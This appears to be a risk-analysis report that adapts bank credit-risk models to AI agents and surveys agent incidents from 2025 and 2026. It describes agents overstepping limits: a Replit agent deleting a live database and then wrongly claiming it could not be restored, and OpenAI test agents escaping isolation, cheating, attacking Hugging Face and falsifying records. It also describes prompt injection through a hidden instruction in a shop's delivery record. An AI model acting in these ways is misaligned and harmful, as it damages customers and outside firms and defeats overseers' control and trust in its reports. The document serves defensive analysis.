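Exposure is what the borrower owes at the moment of default, which may be more than she owes today. Suppose a customer owes 4,000 dollars on a card with a 10,000-dollar limit. People in financial trouble often borrow more before they default, so the bank assumes an exposure of 8,000 dollars. If she has a 2% chance of defaulting and the bank would lose 75% of the debt, the expected loss is 120 dollars. The bank covers expected losses with the interest it charges. It also holds capital, which is its owners' money, to absorb losses far above the average.

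Nagaraj and Lee propose a counterpart for agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability depends on how many steps the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step has the same small chance h of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h at 0.1%, or one step in a thousand, the chance grows like this:

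| Steps before review | Chance of a harmful action | Chance with twice as many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% |

Doubling the number of steps less than doubles this probability, because if the chance over T steps is p, the chance over 2T steps is 2p − p². Nagaraj and Lee mistakenly write that the increase is "super-linear" when h is small. The risk per step can still rise during a long run, for instance when an early mistake leads the agent into later ones, but then h is no longer constant and the formula doesn't apply.

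The formula also leaves out how many harmful actions occur. Over 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a harmful action, an agent takes one harmful action on average, but 37% of runs have none and some have several. Multiplying by the chance of at least one harmful action therefore understates the harm from long runs, and Nagaraj and Lee correct for this in a later version of their model.

Severity is the size of the harm, reduced by the chance of undoing it. That chance is the probability that the bank detects the action in time, multiplied by the probability that it can then repair the damage. Blast radius is how much the action can reach. As with the card limit, this means the agent's reach in a bad situation, including through permissions it normally never uses. A bank should measure severity per account and blast radius as a number of accounts, or use a similar pair of units, so that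 it doesn't count size twice.

#### Reversibility and reach in the card dispute

The refund agent took eight steps to settle the 180-dollar dispute. With h at 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 0.8%. If the harm is a wrong payment of 180 dollars per account and refunds are final, the expected harm is about 1.43 dollars per dispute.

The bank could instead issue a provisional credit, which it can reverse within ten days. If it detects 80% of mistakes in that time and recovers the money in 90% of those cases, it undoes 72% of the harm, leaving 28%. The bank could also give the agent a batch tool that refunds everyone who bought from the same shop, say 5,000 customers.

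| Refund | Accounts within reach | Share of harm that remains | Expected harm per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 1 | 100% | $1.43 |
| Provisional | 1 | 28% | $0.40 |
| Final, with batch tool | 5,000 | 100% | $7,175 |
| Provisional, with batch tool | 5,000 | 28% | $2,009 |

The last two figures are upper bounds, because they assume that every harmful action uses the agent's full reach. If only 1 in 100 did, the expected harm with final refunds would be about 73 dollars per dispute, which is still about 50 times the figure without the batch tool. A better model that halved h would only halve the expected harm, so the bank would reduce it far more by withholding the tool.

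### Where the comparison with credit fails

Nagaraj and Lee say that agents differ from credit models in what the system produces, whether money can make up for the harm, and who causes the worst outcomes.

A credit model produces an estimate, and someone usually has time to question it before money changes hands. An agent produces actions, so the effects of an error matter more than its size. The difference is partly one of degree, since a fraud model that blocks a payment without an employee's involvement is also acting. But blocking a payment is a single kind of action with fairly predictable consequences, and the bank can usually release the payment later.

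Money can't make up for every harm an agent causes. A bank can hold capital against loan losses because both are measured in dollars. But an agent might leak customer records, break a regulation and lose money in the same session, and there is no agreed way to measure those harms on one scale. The safeguards aren't interchangeable either, since hiring more reviewers doesn't make a leaked file secret again. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a bank has to rely on prevention for irreversible harm, because no reserve can undo the action.

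This argument is strong for leaked data but much weaker for money. Its main example of an irreversible harm is a transfer the bank can't recover, typically about $80,000. But the bank's loss is an ordinary sum of money, and banks already hold capital against fraud and operational failures. Banks often can't recover defaulted loans either. If the money belonged to a customer, the bank can compensate her. Whether a reserve helps therefore depends on what was lost as well as on whether the action can be reversed.

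The worst outcomes mostly come from attackers who adapt. Past default rates are a reasonable guide to future ones, at least while the economy stays much the same, because borrowers as a group aren't trying to defeat the model. An attacker looks for whatever the bank's tests missed and changes method when one stops working, so a low rate of past harm is weaker evidence of safety than a low rate of past defaults is of future repayment. Nagaraj and Lee add that a system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in real use.

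Thieves have been adapting to fraud detectors since the 1990s, so this is more a difference between agents and credit models than between agents and predictive AI in general. But a thief may be able to make an agent act for him, rather than just try to get past it as he would a fraud detector.

#### Prompt injection

The best-known way to do this is prompt injection. A language model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part came from and train the model to prioritize the bank's instructions over anything in a document. The trained model tends to do so, but no part of the software guarantees it.

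Database programs once had a similar weakness. Attackers could type commands into a form field meant for a name or address, and the database would run them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation for language models, which are useful partly because they can act on instructions in ordinary text.

In the disputed payment, the agent requested a delivery record from the shop. A dishonest shop could add a sentence to that record, in white text on a white background, stating that the bank has already confirmed delivery and that the dispute should be closed. An employee wouldn't see the sentence, but the model would read it. If the model follows it, the customer loses her refund. Nobody has broken into the bank's systems, and the agent has used only permissions the bank gave it.

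Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of injected instructions and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, by the same formula as for the agent's steps. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

The most dependable defences don't require the model to detect the trick. If the refund tool can pay only the card that made the purchase, an instruction to pay a stranger's account will fail however convincing it is. This limit wouldn't stop the dishonest shop, which wants the agent to do nothing. To stop the shop, the bank would need to get the delivery record from an independent source, such as the courier.

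### Why the factors rise together

Estimating the three factors separately and multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer when the same event makes all of them worse. A successful attack makes harmful actions more likely. The attacker may also delay detection by hiding the evidence, and widen the agent's reach by using permissions the agent rarely needs.

Here is a made-up example. In 97% of sessions nobody attacks the agent, and in 3% somebody does.

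| | Chance of harm | Share that remains | Money within reach | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary session | 1% | 20% | $200 | $0.40 |
| Attacked session | 50% | 80% | $1,000 | $400 |
| Average of each column | 2.47% | 21.8% | $224 | $12.39 |

Multiplying the averages in the last row (2.47% × 21.8% × 224 dollars) gives 1.21 dollars. The true average is ten times that, almost all of it from the few attacked sessions. Credit analysts call this wrong-way risk, which lenders face when borrowers draw heavily on their credit lines just as they become likely to default.

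Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, again with attacks in 3% of them. An attack raised the chance of a financially harmful action from 0.4% to 18% per step, so the chance of at least one such action in a session rose from about 5% to 91%. It also cut the recoverable share from 85% to 25% and made the reach 2.5 times as large. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true expected loss was $1,775. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% were under attack.

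Nagaraj and Lee chose these illustrative numbers to be plausible and built the link between the factors into the simulation, so the results can't show how strong that link is in real systems. They show that a bank could estimate each factor correctly and still get the total badly wrong. A bank can partly avoid this error by estimating attacked and ordinary sessions separately, though it would still have to guess how common attacks are.

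They also tested which attacks would break through a fixed set of safeguards. A moderate increase in every factor at once pushed the harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times each of the bank's limits, while some much larger changes to a single factor exceeded only one or two limits. If real attacks behave like this, a testing team would learn more from combining moderate changes than from making one extreme change.

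### Many agents on one model

Banks lend to many people because some borrowers' good luck partly offsets others' bad luck. If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults will rarely be far from what the bank expects. A recession makes that number much less predictable because it affects many borrowers at once.

A foundation model can have a similar effect on agents. If a new version misreads a common type of document, or an injected instruction works against it, every agent that uses the model is exposed at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee show why adding agents doesn't remove this risk. In their example, scaled to dollars, each period has a 3% chance of a shared fault that costs 100 dollars per agent, and each agent's own mistakes cost 15 dollars on average. The average total is 3 + 15 = 18 dollars per agent.

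With enough agents, losses from their separate mistakes average out to 15 dollars per agent, so the periods with the shared fault are the worst ones. They make up three-fifths of the worst 5% of periods. The fault therefore adds 60 dollars per agent to the average loss across that 5%, bringing it to 75 dollars. The average would be the same for a million agents as for a few thousand.

In their simulation, a single agent needed a reserve of 2,245 dollars to cover its recoverable losses 99% of the time. The reserve per agent fell to 153 dollars for 256 independent agents and to 782 dollars, about five times as much, for 256 agents on one model. Pooling therefore cut the reserve per agent by 93% for independent agents and by 65% for agents on one model. These figures are illustrative too, and they don't support the same paper's claim that a fleet on one model gets no benefit from diversification.

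#### Do different models fail independently?

Concern about shared dependence predates agents. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each firm yet leave society worse off if they all use it, because they make the same mistakes. The obvious remedy is to use models from several suppliers, but how well that works depends on how different the models are.

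In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests that the models share much of their training text and that developers tune them in similar ways. It also notes signs that some answers had leaked into the training data.

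A high correlation of this kind can arise even when models share no information, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on what they would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include.

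Evidence on identical wrong answers is more informative, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. It concludes that counting suppliers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

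For a bank that wants a second model to check the first, how often the two make the same errors matters more than why. If the first model wrongly approves 2% of refunds and the second, erring independently, misses 10% of those errors, 0.2% of all refunds are wrongly approved by both. If the second misses 60% of them, that rises to 1.2%. The bank can measure the overlap by testing both models on the same past cases, including some with injected instructions. Results on forecasting questions don't measure how often both would approve the same bad refund.

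### How failures spread between agents

Agents can also affect one another directly, by passing on corrupted data, sharing a stolen password, or persuading another agent to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee model this like an epidemic, where the spread depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises on average. If each agent is linked to four others and the compromise crosses each link 20% of the time, that number is 0.8, and an outbreak dies out after reaching about five agents on average, counting the first. If the compromise crosses each link half the time, the number is 2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of a large fleet.

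Splitting such a fleet into 16 groups with no links between them limits an outbreak that starts in one place to about 5% of the agents. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every group avoids this limit.

Agents that exchange messages can spread harm without a technical flaw. A compromised agent might give another a plausible reason to issue a refund, and the second agent would issue it using its own legitimate permissions. Separating networks and passwords wouldn't block this route. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical links, which is too few to sustain a large outbreak. Persuasion adds 0.4, and the total of 1.2 allows an outbreak to reach 31% of the fleet. This assumes that a persuaded agent can then spread the compromise through both technical links and persuasion. If it could only pass on the message, the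 outbreak would stay small.

The paper also describes how agents could fail together without sharing a model. If agents at different firms pay some attention to what the others are doing, and more in a crisis, their behaviour would become more alike just when that is most dangerous. Buying different models wouldn't help. The idea is plausible, since people in markets behave like this, but nobody has tested whether agents follow others more under stress. In an experiment by Hansen and Lee, which the paper discusses, language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. The models copied others more when instructed to maximise profit, so how a firm instructs its agents may matter as much as which model it buys.

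#### Tracing failures through a graph

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, approach the same problem more practically. They draw each agent as a point and add an arrow wherever one agent uses another's output. When an agent fails a test, software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Blast radius here means those dependent agents, whereas in the expected-harm formula it means the accounts or dollars an action can reach.

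In a simulation with 17 agents at an imaginary bank, the agent that executes trades fails its test. Six agents that depend on it stop, and the other ten keep running. The dependency graph makes it easy to identify which agents to stop, and it would reveal dependencies that a plain list of models would miss. But three of the six blocked agents monitor position limits, calculate exposure to trading partners and send alerts when the bank exceeds a limit. Blocking them prevents the bank from relying on bad data but also removes some of its warnings during a failure, so the bank would need a backup for those tasks.

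The two methods also make different assumptions about how failures spread. In the epidemic model, a compromise crosses each link with some probability, while Narayanan and Nagaraj treat every downstream agent as contaminated. Their rule is more cautious for deciding what to switch off, but it takes effect only after a test has caught the failure, so it doesn't limit what the agents do before then.

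The graph also leaves out any shared foundation model, because all its points are agents. The ten agents that keep running might use the same model as the one that failed. If all 17 agents used the same model and the graph included it as a point, a fault in the model would block every agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj have a separate rule for model changes, which suspends each affected agent until it passes new tests. That rule covers a new version from the supplier, but not a flaw that was already in the model.

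Their risk score for individual agents takes reversibility into account. A tool that makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, counts ten times as much as one that reads internal data. But the tool score has a cap, which an agent reaches with either 4 wire-transfer tools or 40 read-only ones. In their example, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools gets a higher tool score than the agent that executes trades. The indexer still ranks far lower overall because its potential impact and autonomy are low.

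Nagaraj is an author of both papers, so their agreement that agents' risks spread isn't independent confirmation. Neither simulation ran a language model.

### Is prevention the only safeguard that works?

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that only prevention can bring the risk of irreversible harm down to an acceptable level, however much a bank spends on detection and reversal. Prevention here means making the action impossible for the agent.

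The argument uses the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose 59 sessions in 10,000 include an irreversible transfer of at least 50,000 dollars. The worst 1% is 100 sessions, so their average loss is at least 59 × 50,000 ÷ 100, or 29,500 dollars. If the bank will tolerate an average of only 2,500 dollars, this is far too high. The transfers can't be reversed, so if review can't reduce the losses either, the bank has to stop the agent from making such transfers.

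The conclusion follows only because the model assumes that review can't intercept the transfer. That assumption holds for review after the transfer, but a reviewer can stop a transfer beforehand. In the paper's simulation of a customer-service agent, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review sometimes works, it can partly replace prevention.

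In their figures, the typical transfer is well above 50,000 dollars, and the worst 1% of sessions lose about 148,000 dollars on average. Reviewers would have to stop at least 98% of the harmful transfers to bring that average loss down to 2,500 dollars. In the Anthropic test described earlier, both the human testers and the automated check stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because those commands were for coding work and the 2,500-dollar limit is arbitrary. It still suggests that the practical advice is sound for very large irreversible actions, even though the theorem doesn't prove it for a bank that reviews transfers in advance.

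Review and prevention also overlap. In an example about hospital agents, Nagaraj and Lee count mandatory approval by a clinician as prevention, because the agent can't complete the action alone. By that definition, requiring a bank employee to approve each large refund is also prevention, even if she approves everything without reading it. Unlike a cap in the scaffold, which works without anyone's attention, approval depends on how well the person reviews each request.

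For the refund agent, a sensible combination would be a fixed limit of $500, payment only to the original card, and no batch tool. These limits would interfere with very few honest disputes. Prevention is harder to justify when the dangerous action is the agent's main job. An agent whose job is to send large payments needs permission to send them, so the bank has to rely on careful review.

### Software that acted before language models

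Most of this account also applies to older software. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When customers' orders arrived, that server ran a function the firm had stopped using years before. The server kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when the customers' orders had been filled. It made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

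The trades happened too fast for anyone to review them individually. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but staff didn't act on them. During the incident, employees made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. No language model was involved, so speed, final transactions and missed warnings are risks of automation in general.

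The formula assumes a small, independent chance of error at each step, as with an agent that occasionally misreads a document, so it does not describe Knight's failure. Knight's server was wrong repeatedly for a single reason, and the loss depended on how quickly someone could stop it. A bank should therefore limit how much an agent can pay out per hour as well as per action. If the refund agent can issue 500 dollars at a time and handles 200 disputes an hour, a fault that affects every case could cost 100,000 dollars an hour. A limit of 10,000 dollars an hour would stop the payments after six minutes.

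Shared dependence isn't new either. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at banks and airlines.

Language models add to the risk in two main ways. First, they widen the range of possible mistakes. Knight's software could only trade shares, and engineers could trace the fault to particular lines of code. A refund agent can combine its tools in ways nobody planned, and may handle the same case differently on a second run. Second, outsiders can influence an agent through the material it reads, whereas no customer could have made Knight's server misbehave by putting a sentence in a document. If an agent reads only the bank's own records, this second risk largely disappears, and ordinary controls on automated systems cover much more of the overall risk.

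### Using the formula without good estimates

Nagaraj and Lee say they haven't estimated their parameters from real systems, and they call doing so the main unsolved problem. Some factors are much easier to estimate than others. A bank can read blast radius from its list of permissions, and it can measure reversibility by making test payments and trying to recover them. The chance of an ordinary mistake takes more work to estimate, because employees would have to check thousands of steps, as they would with a chatbot's answers. The chance of a successful attack is the hardest to estimate, because attackers change their methods. A fault that hits every agent at once may not have happened yet, so there may be no past cases to estimate its chance from.

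The formula can still help a bank choose between designs. Provisional credits removed 72% of the expected harm in the card dispute, and they would remove the same share whether h was 0.1% or 1%. The comparison fails only if the design also changes h. Changing the blast radius can do this, since an agent that can refund 5,000 accounts is a more attractive target than one that can refund a single card.

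## What has gone wrong with deployed and tested agents?

Most publicly known agent failures date from 2025 and 2026. Some were ordinary mistakes. In other cases, an outsider hijacked the agent, its operator used it to do harm, or the agent went beyond its assigned task.

| Cause | Case | Live use or test | Missing safeguard | Was the harm undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Replit's deletion of a database, July 2025 | Live product, on a customer's trial project | Separation of test data from live data | Yes, the customer recovered the data |
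| Ordinary error | Project Vend, 2025 | Experiment with real money and customers | Special defences against manipulation | No, but losing weeks became rare later |
| Hijacking | Flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Live product, attacked only by researchers | Reliable filtering of hidden instructions | No known harm, and Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| Misuse | Espionage with Claude Code, September 2025 | Live | The attackers got past the model's refusals | No, stolen data stays stolen |
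| Misuse | Intrusions at South Korean banks, autumn 2026 | Live | The attacker controlled the agent's software | No, for the same reason |
| Exceeding the task | Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test that reached live systems | OpenAI's usual classifiers and some refusals | Partly: Hugging Face stopped it, but the agents had copied private data |

### Ordinary error

Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. After the deletion, the agent told him that restoring the old version wouldn't work, but he was able to recover the data.

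Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation (NDTV, 2025). Replit also began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its restore function and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The freeze had apparently been little more than a written instruction to the model, like a refund limit in a prompt, whereas separate databases prevent the agent from accessing live data.

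Much of the coverage quoted the agent's explanation that it had panicked. That is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model asked to explain a mistake will write something plausible, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

Anthropic's shopkeeping trials produced smaller mistakes over a longer period. In the first phase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in the company's office under the name Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers and set prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

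The second phase used newer models and better tools, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. The agent now had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. The company changed several other things at the same time, and its staff had begun to tire of haggling, so we can't tell from the trial how much each change contributed.

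Adding a second agent as chief executive didn't help much. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop just as much revenue. It rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they had the same blind spots.

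The agents also made mistakes that a human manager would probably have caught. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a kind of deal that US law has banned since 1958. Claudius offered an employee work as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone, and the 10 dollars an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, but the agent had no access to a payment interface and had to ask a person to make each purchase, which limited how much money a bad decision could lose.

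Many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the agent, so its error rate is a poor estimate of what it would be in a shop with ordinary customers. But a bank's refund agent will also attract people who try to trick it, and they will have more to gain than the employees did.

### Hijacking by an outsider

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without the user clicking on anything. Copilot is an assistant that can search its user's email and files. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

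The case confirms that prompt injection worked against a widely sold product, but not that anyone used it to steal data. Copilot was closer to a chat assistant than to an agent with a goal, but having access to private material and a way for information to get out was enough to make it vulnerable. The refund agent in this report has both, since it reads customers' histories and sends messages.

Real attacks of this kind may be hard to spot because a hijacked agent still works within its own permissions, so its log can look like normal work.

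Defences against prompt injection may have side effects. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, this happened after the agent's context was reset, and the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, but says it is not sure.

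### Misuse by the operator

People can also misuse an agent that works much as designed. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions per target. The company closed the group's accounts and notified the organisations it could identify.

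Anthropic also reported that Claude had sometimes overstated its findings or invented passwords that didn't work, so hallucination slowed the attackers down too. The figures come from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for anyone else to check them.

From late September to early October 2026, an attacker used agents to break into several South Korean financial firms and steal data, according to a report by CrowdStrike. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports 25,000 people affected at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. Kookmin Bank reported a leak of 119 customers' data, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). By then, at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named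 as targets in local reports, but nobody has confirmed how many of them this attacker attacked.

CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It found personal details that probably belong to the attacker, but a man who answered a call to the phone number in its report said he knew nothing about the matter.

The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model, supplemented by GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, which served as the scaffold for other companies' models. Some headlines linked the attacks to Claude, which is a little misleading, because the known requests to Claude itself were for help finding places to sell Korean data and writing a résumé.

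In the espionage case, Anthropic could close the accounts, but anyone can download the DeepSeek and GLM models and run them privately. The hacking tool, ARTEX, is also open source. No supplier can cut off a person who runs everything on their own machines, so the banks had to rely on their own defences. The problem has since spread beyond South Korea. AND Magazine's *Part 2* mentions an FBI alert of 13 November that warned of hackers using ARTEX to automate intrusions.

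### Exceeding the assigned task

The largest known case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that guard its public products, and with models that refused fewer requests.

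Many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most about 3.5% took part in the attack, but that was enough to do serious damage.

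The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Others later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents also accessed four accounts on other services, as OpenAI (2026) had reported in July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems. OpenAI shut down and locked away the research model mainly responsible, and said its customers' data was unaffected.

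#### Why the agents did it

In July, OpenAI first said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents had already obtained their answers by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. The agents expected the software to also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so the attack didn't affect their scores.

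Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things the longer they worked.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised, but took part anyway. When one hesitated, another gave it the go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. The incident is a real example of the persuasion between agents that Nagaraj and Lee could only simulate.

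Warning signs appeared well before July. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and one OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what the messages meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. California sued OpenAI in November. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's claims, not yet tested in court, that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack.

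#### Other agents that went too far

Anthropic's tests have also reached real systems. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, describes one test in which a harmful software package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another, a research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into a real company's application. Unlike most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, it stopped after identifying the system as real.

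In September 2026, Australia's government said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health statistics portals in June. The Business Times calls the breach one of the first known cases of an agent hacking a government system.

More recently, in October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately tested agents' persistence by asking them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly telling them never to stop or give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian summary of the published accounts, reports that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the mathematics benchmark involved. Some posed as Epoch staff. Epoch set up a decoy, which received 36,411 requests in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned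 to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

The result isn't very surprising given those instructions. But the Hugging Face attack, the scan of 9,000 targets and this experiment all began with agents that couldn't complete their task, and only Trajectory Labs created that situation on purpose. Impossible tasks also come up in ordinary work, such as when a refund agent needs a delivery record that a shop has lost. The agent should have an easy way to pass the case to a person, and its developers should test whether it does so.

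The UK AI Security Institute's results include the total number of runs, so a rate can be estimated. Of 122 runs, 10 included unsanctioned actions, 19 in all. That is about 8% of runs, but the sample is small and the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If the 19 actions had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in about 18 runs. They appeared in only 10, which suggests that an agent that has broken the rules once is more likely to do so again. A formula that treats every step as independent would therefore predict too many bad runs and too little harm in each.

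US banks have taken these cases as a warning about their own agents. Several now limit how long agents can work and keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). Both measures address problems seen at OpenAI, where long runs led to riskier behaviour and some agents altered parts of their own records. Reuters adds that no such incident has affected a bank so far. The South Korean intrusions don't contradict this, because the agents in those cases belonged to the attacker.

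### What incident counts can and can't show

Nobody knows how many agent incidents there have been, and the published totals count different things. The security company Manifold lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 at OpenAI alone. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents across more than one company, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm.

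Manifold counts only harmful actions that the agent's operator did not intend. That definition would exclude the espionage campaign and the South Korean intrusions, which probably did more harm to outsiders than most of the incidents on the list. A total in the tens of thousands, by contrast, must consist mostly of minor events.

Public databases add errors of their own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. The monitor also has at least two entries for the Hugging Face breach, so anyone counting entries would count it more than once. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) notes that no customer data was stolen, but OECD's *OpenAI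 AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists data theft among the effects.

Companies also choose what to disclose. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. The company knew about it for weeks before outside researchers published their evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That may be true, but outsiders can't tell how common a failure is if companies don't report repeat incidents.

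Selective reporting can also make careful companies look worse. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often in the incident lists partly because they run many tests and publish some of the results. A company that never checks its agents' logs will have few incidents to report, so readers can't tell from the lists which company's agents are safest.

The reports that do appear are often late and incomplete. In Manifold's list, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Reports gave a full account of the root cause for only about 14 of the 59 incidents (24%), and named the exact model and version for only 12%. Without those details, a bank can't tell whether it uses the same model or whether the supplier has fixed the problem.

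The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was good, but it had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided the computing credits and could redact non-public information. They say any redaction important to their conclusions is marked in the report. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small passages that agents had falsified.

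An agent's written reasoning is often the best clue to why it acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed a plan to cheat on a test by skipping parts of it. The paper also cites evidence that models penalised for such reasoning can learn to hide it, so developers could lose this clue while trying to improve behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events.

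The largest gap in the evidence is the total number of runs, which no public source gives. Fifty-nine incidents would be alarming in 10,000 runs but a tiny fraction of a billion. The UK results and the Hugging Face test provide rough rates of dangerous behaviour in tests, but not among agents doing office work.

#### How much do the tests count?

Several of the worst cases came from tests with weaker safeguards than a customer would get, or with faulty barriers between the agent and the outside world. These cases are not a valid basis for estimating how often a bank's refund agent will attack another company. That agent has six tools, a short task and no reason to look for a benchmark's scoring software.

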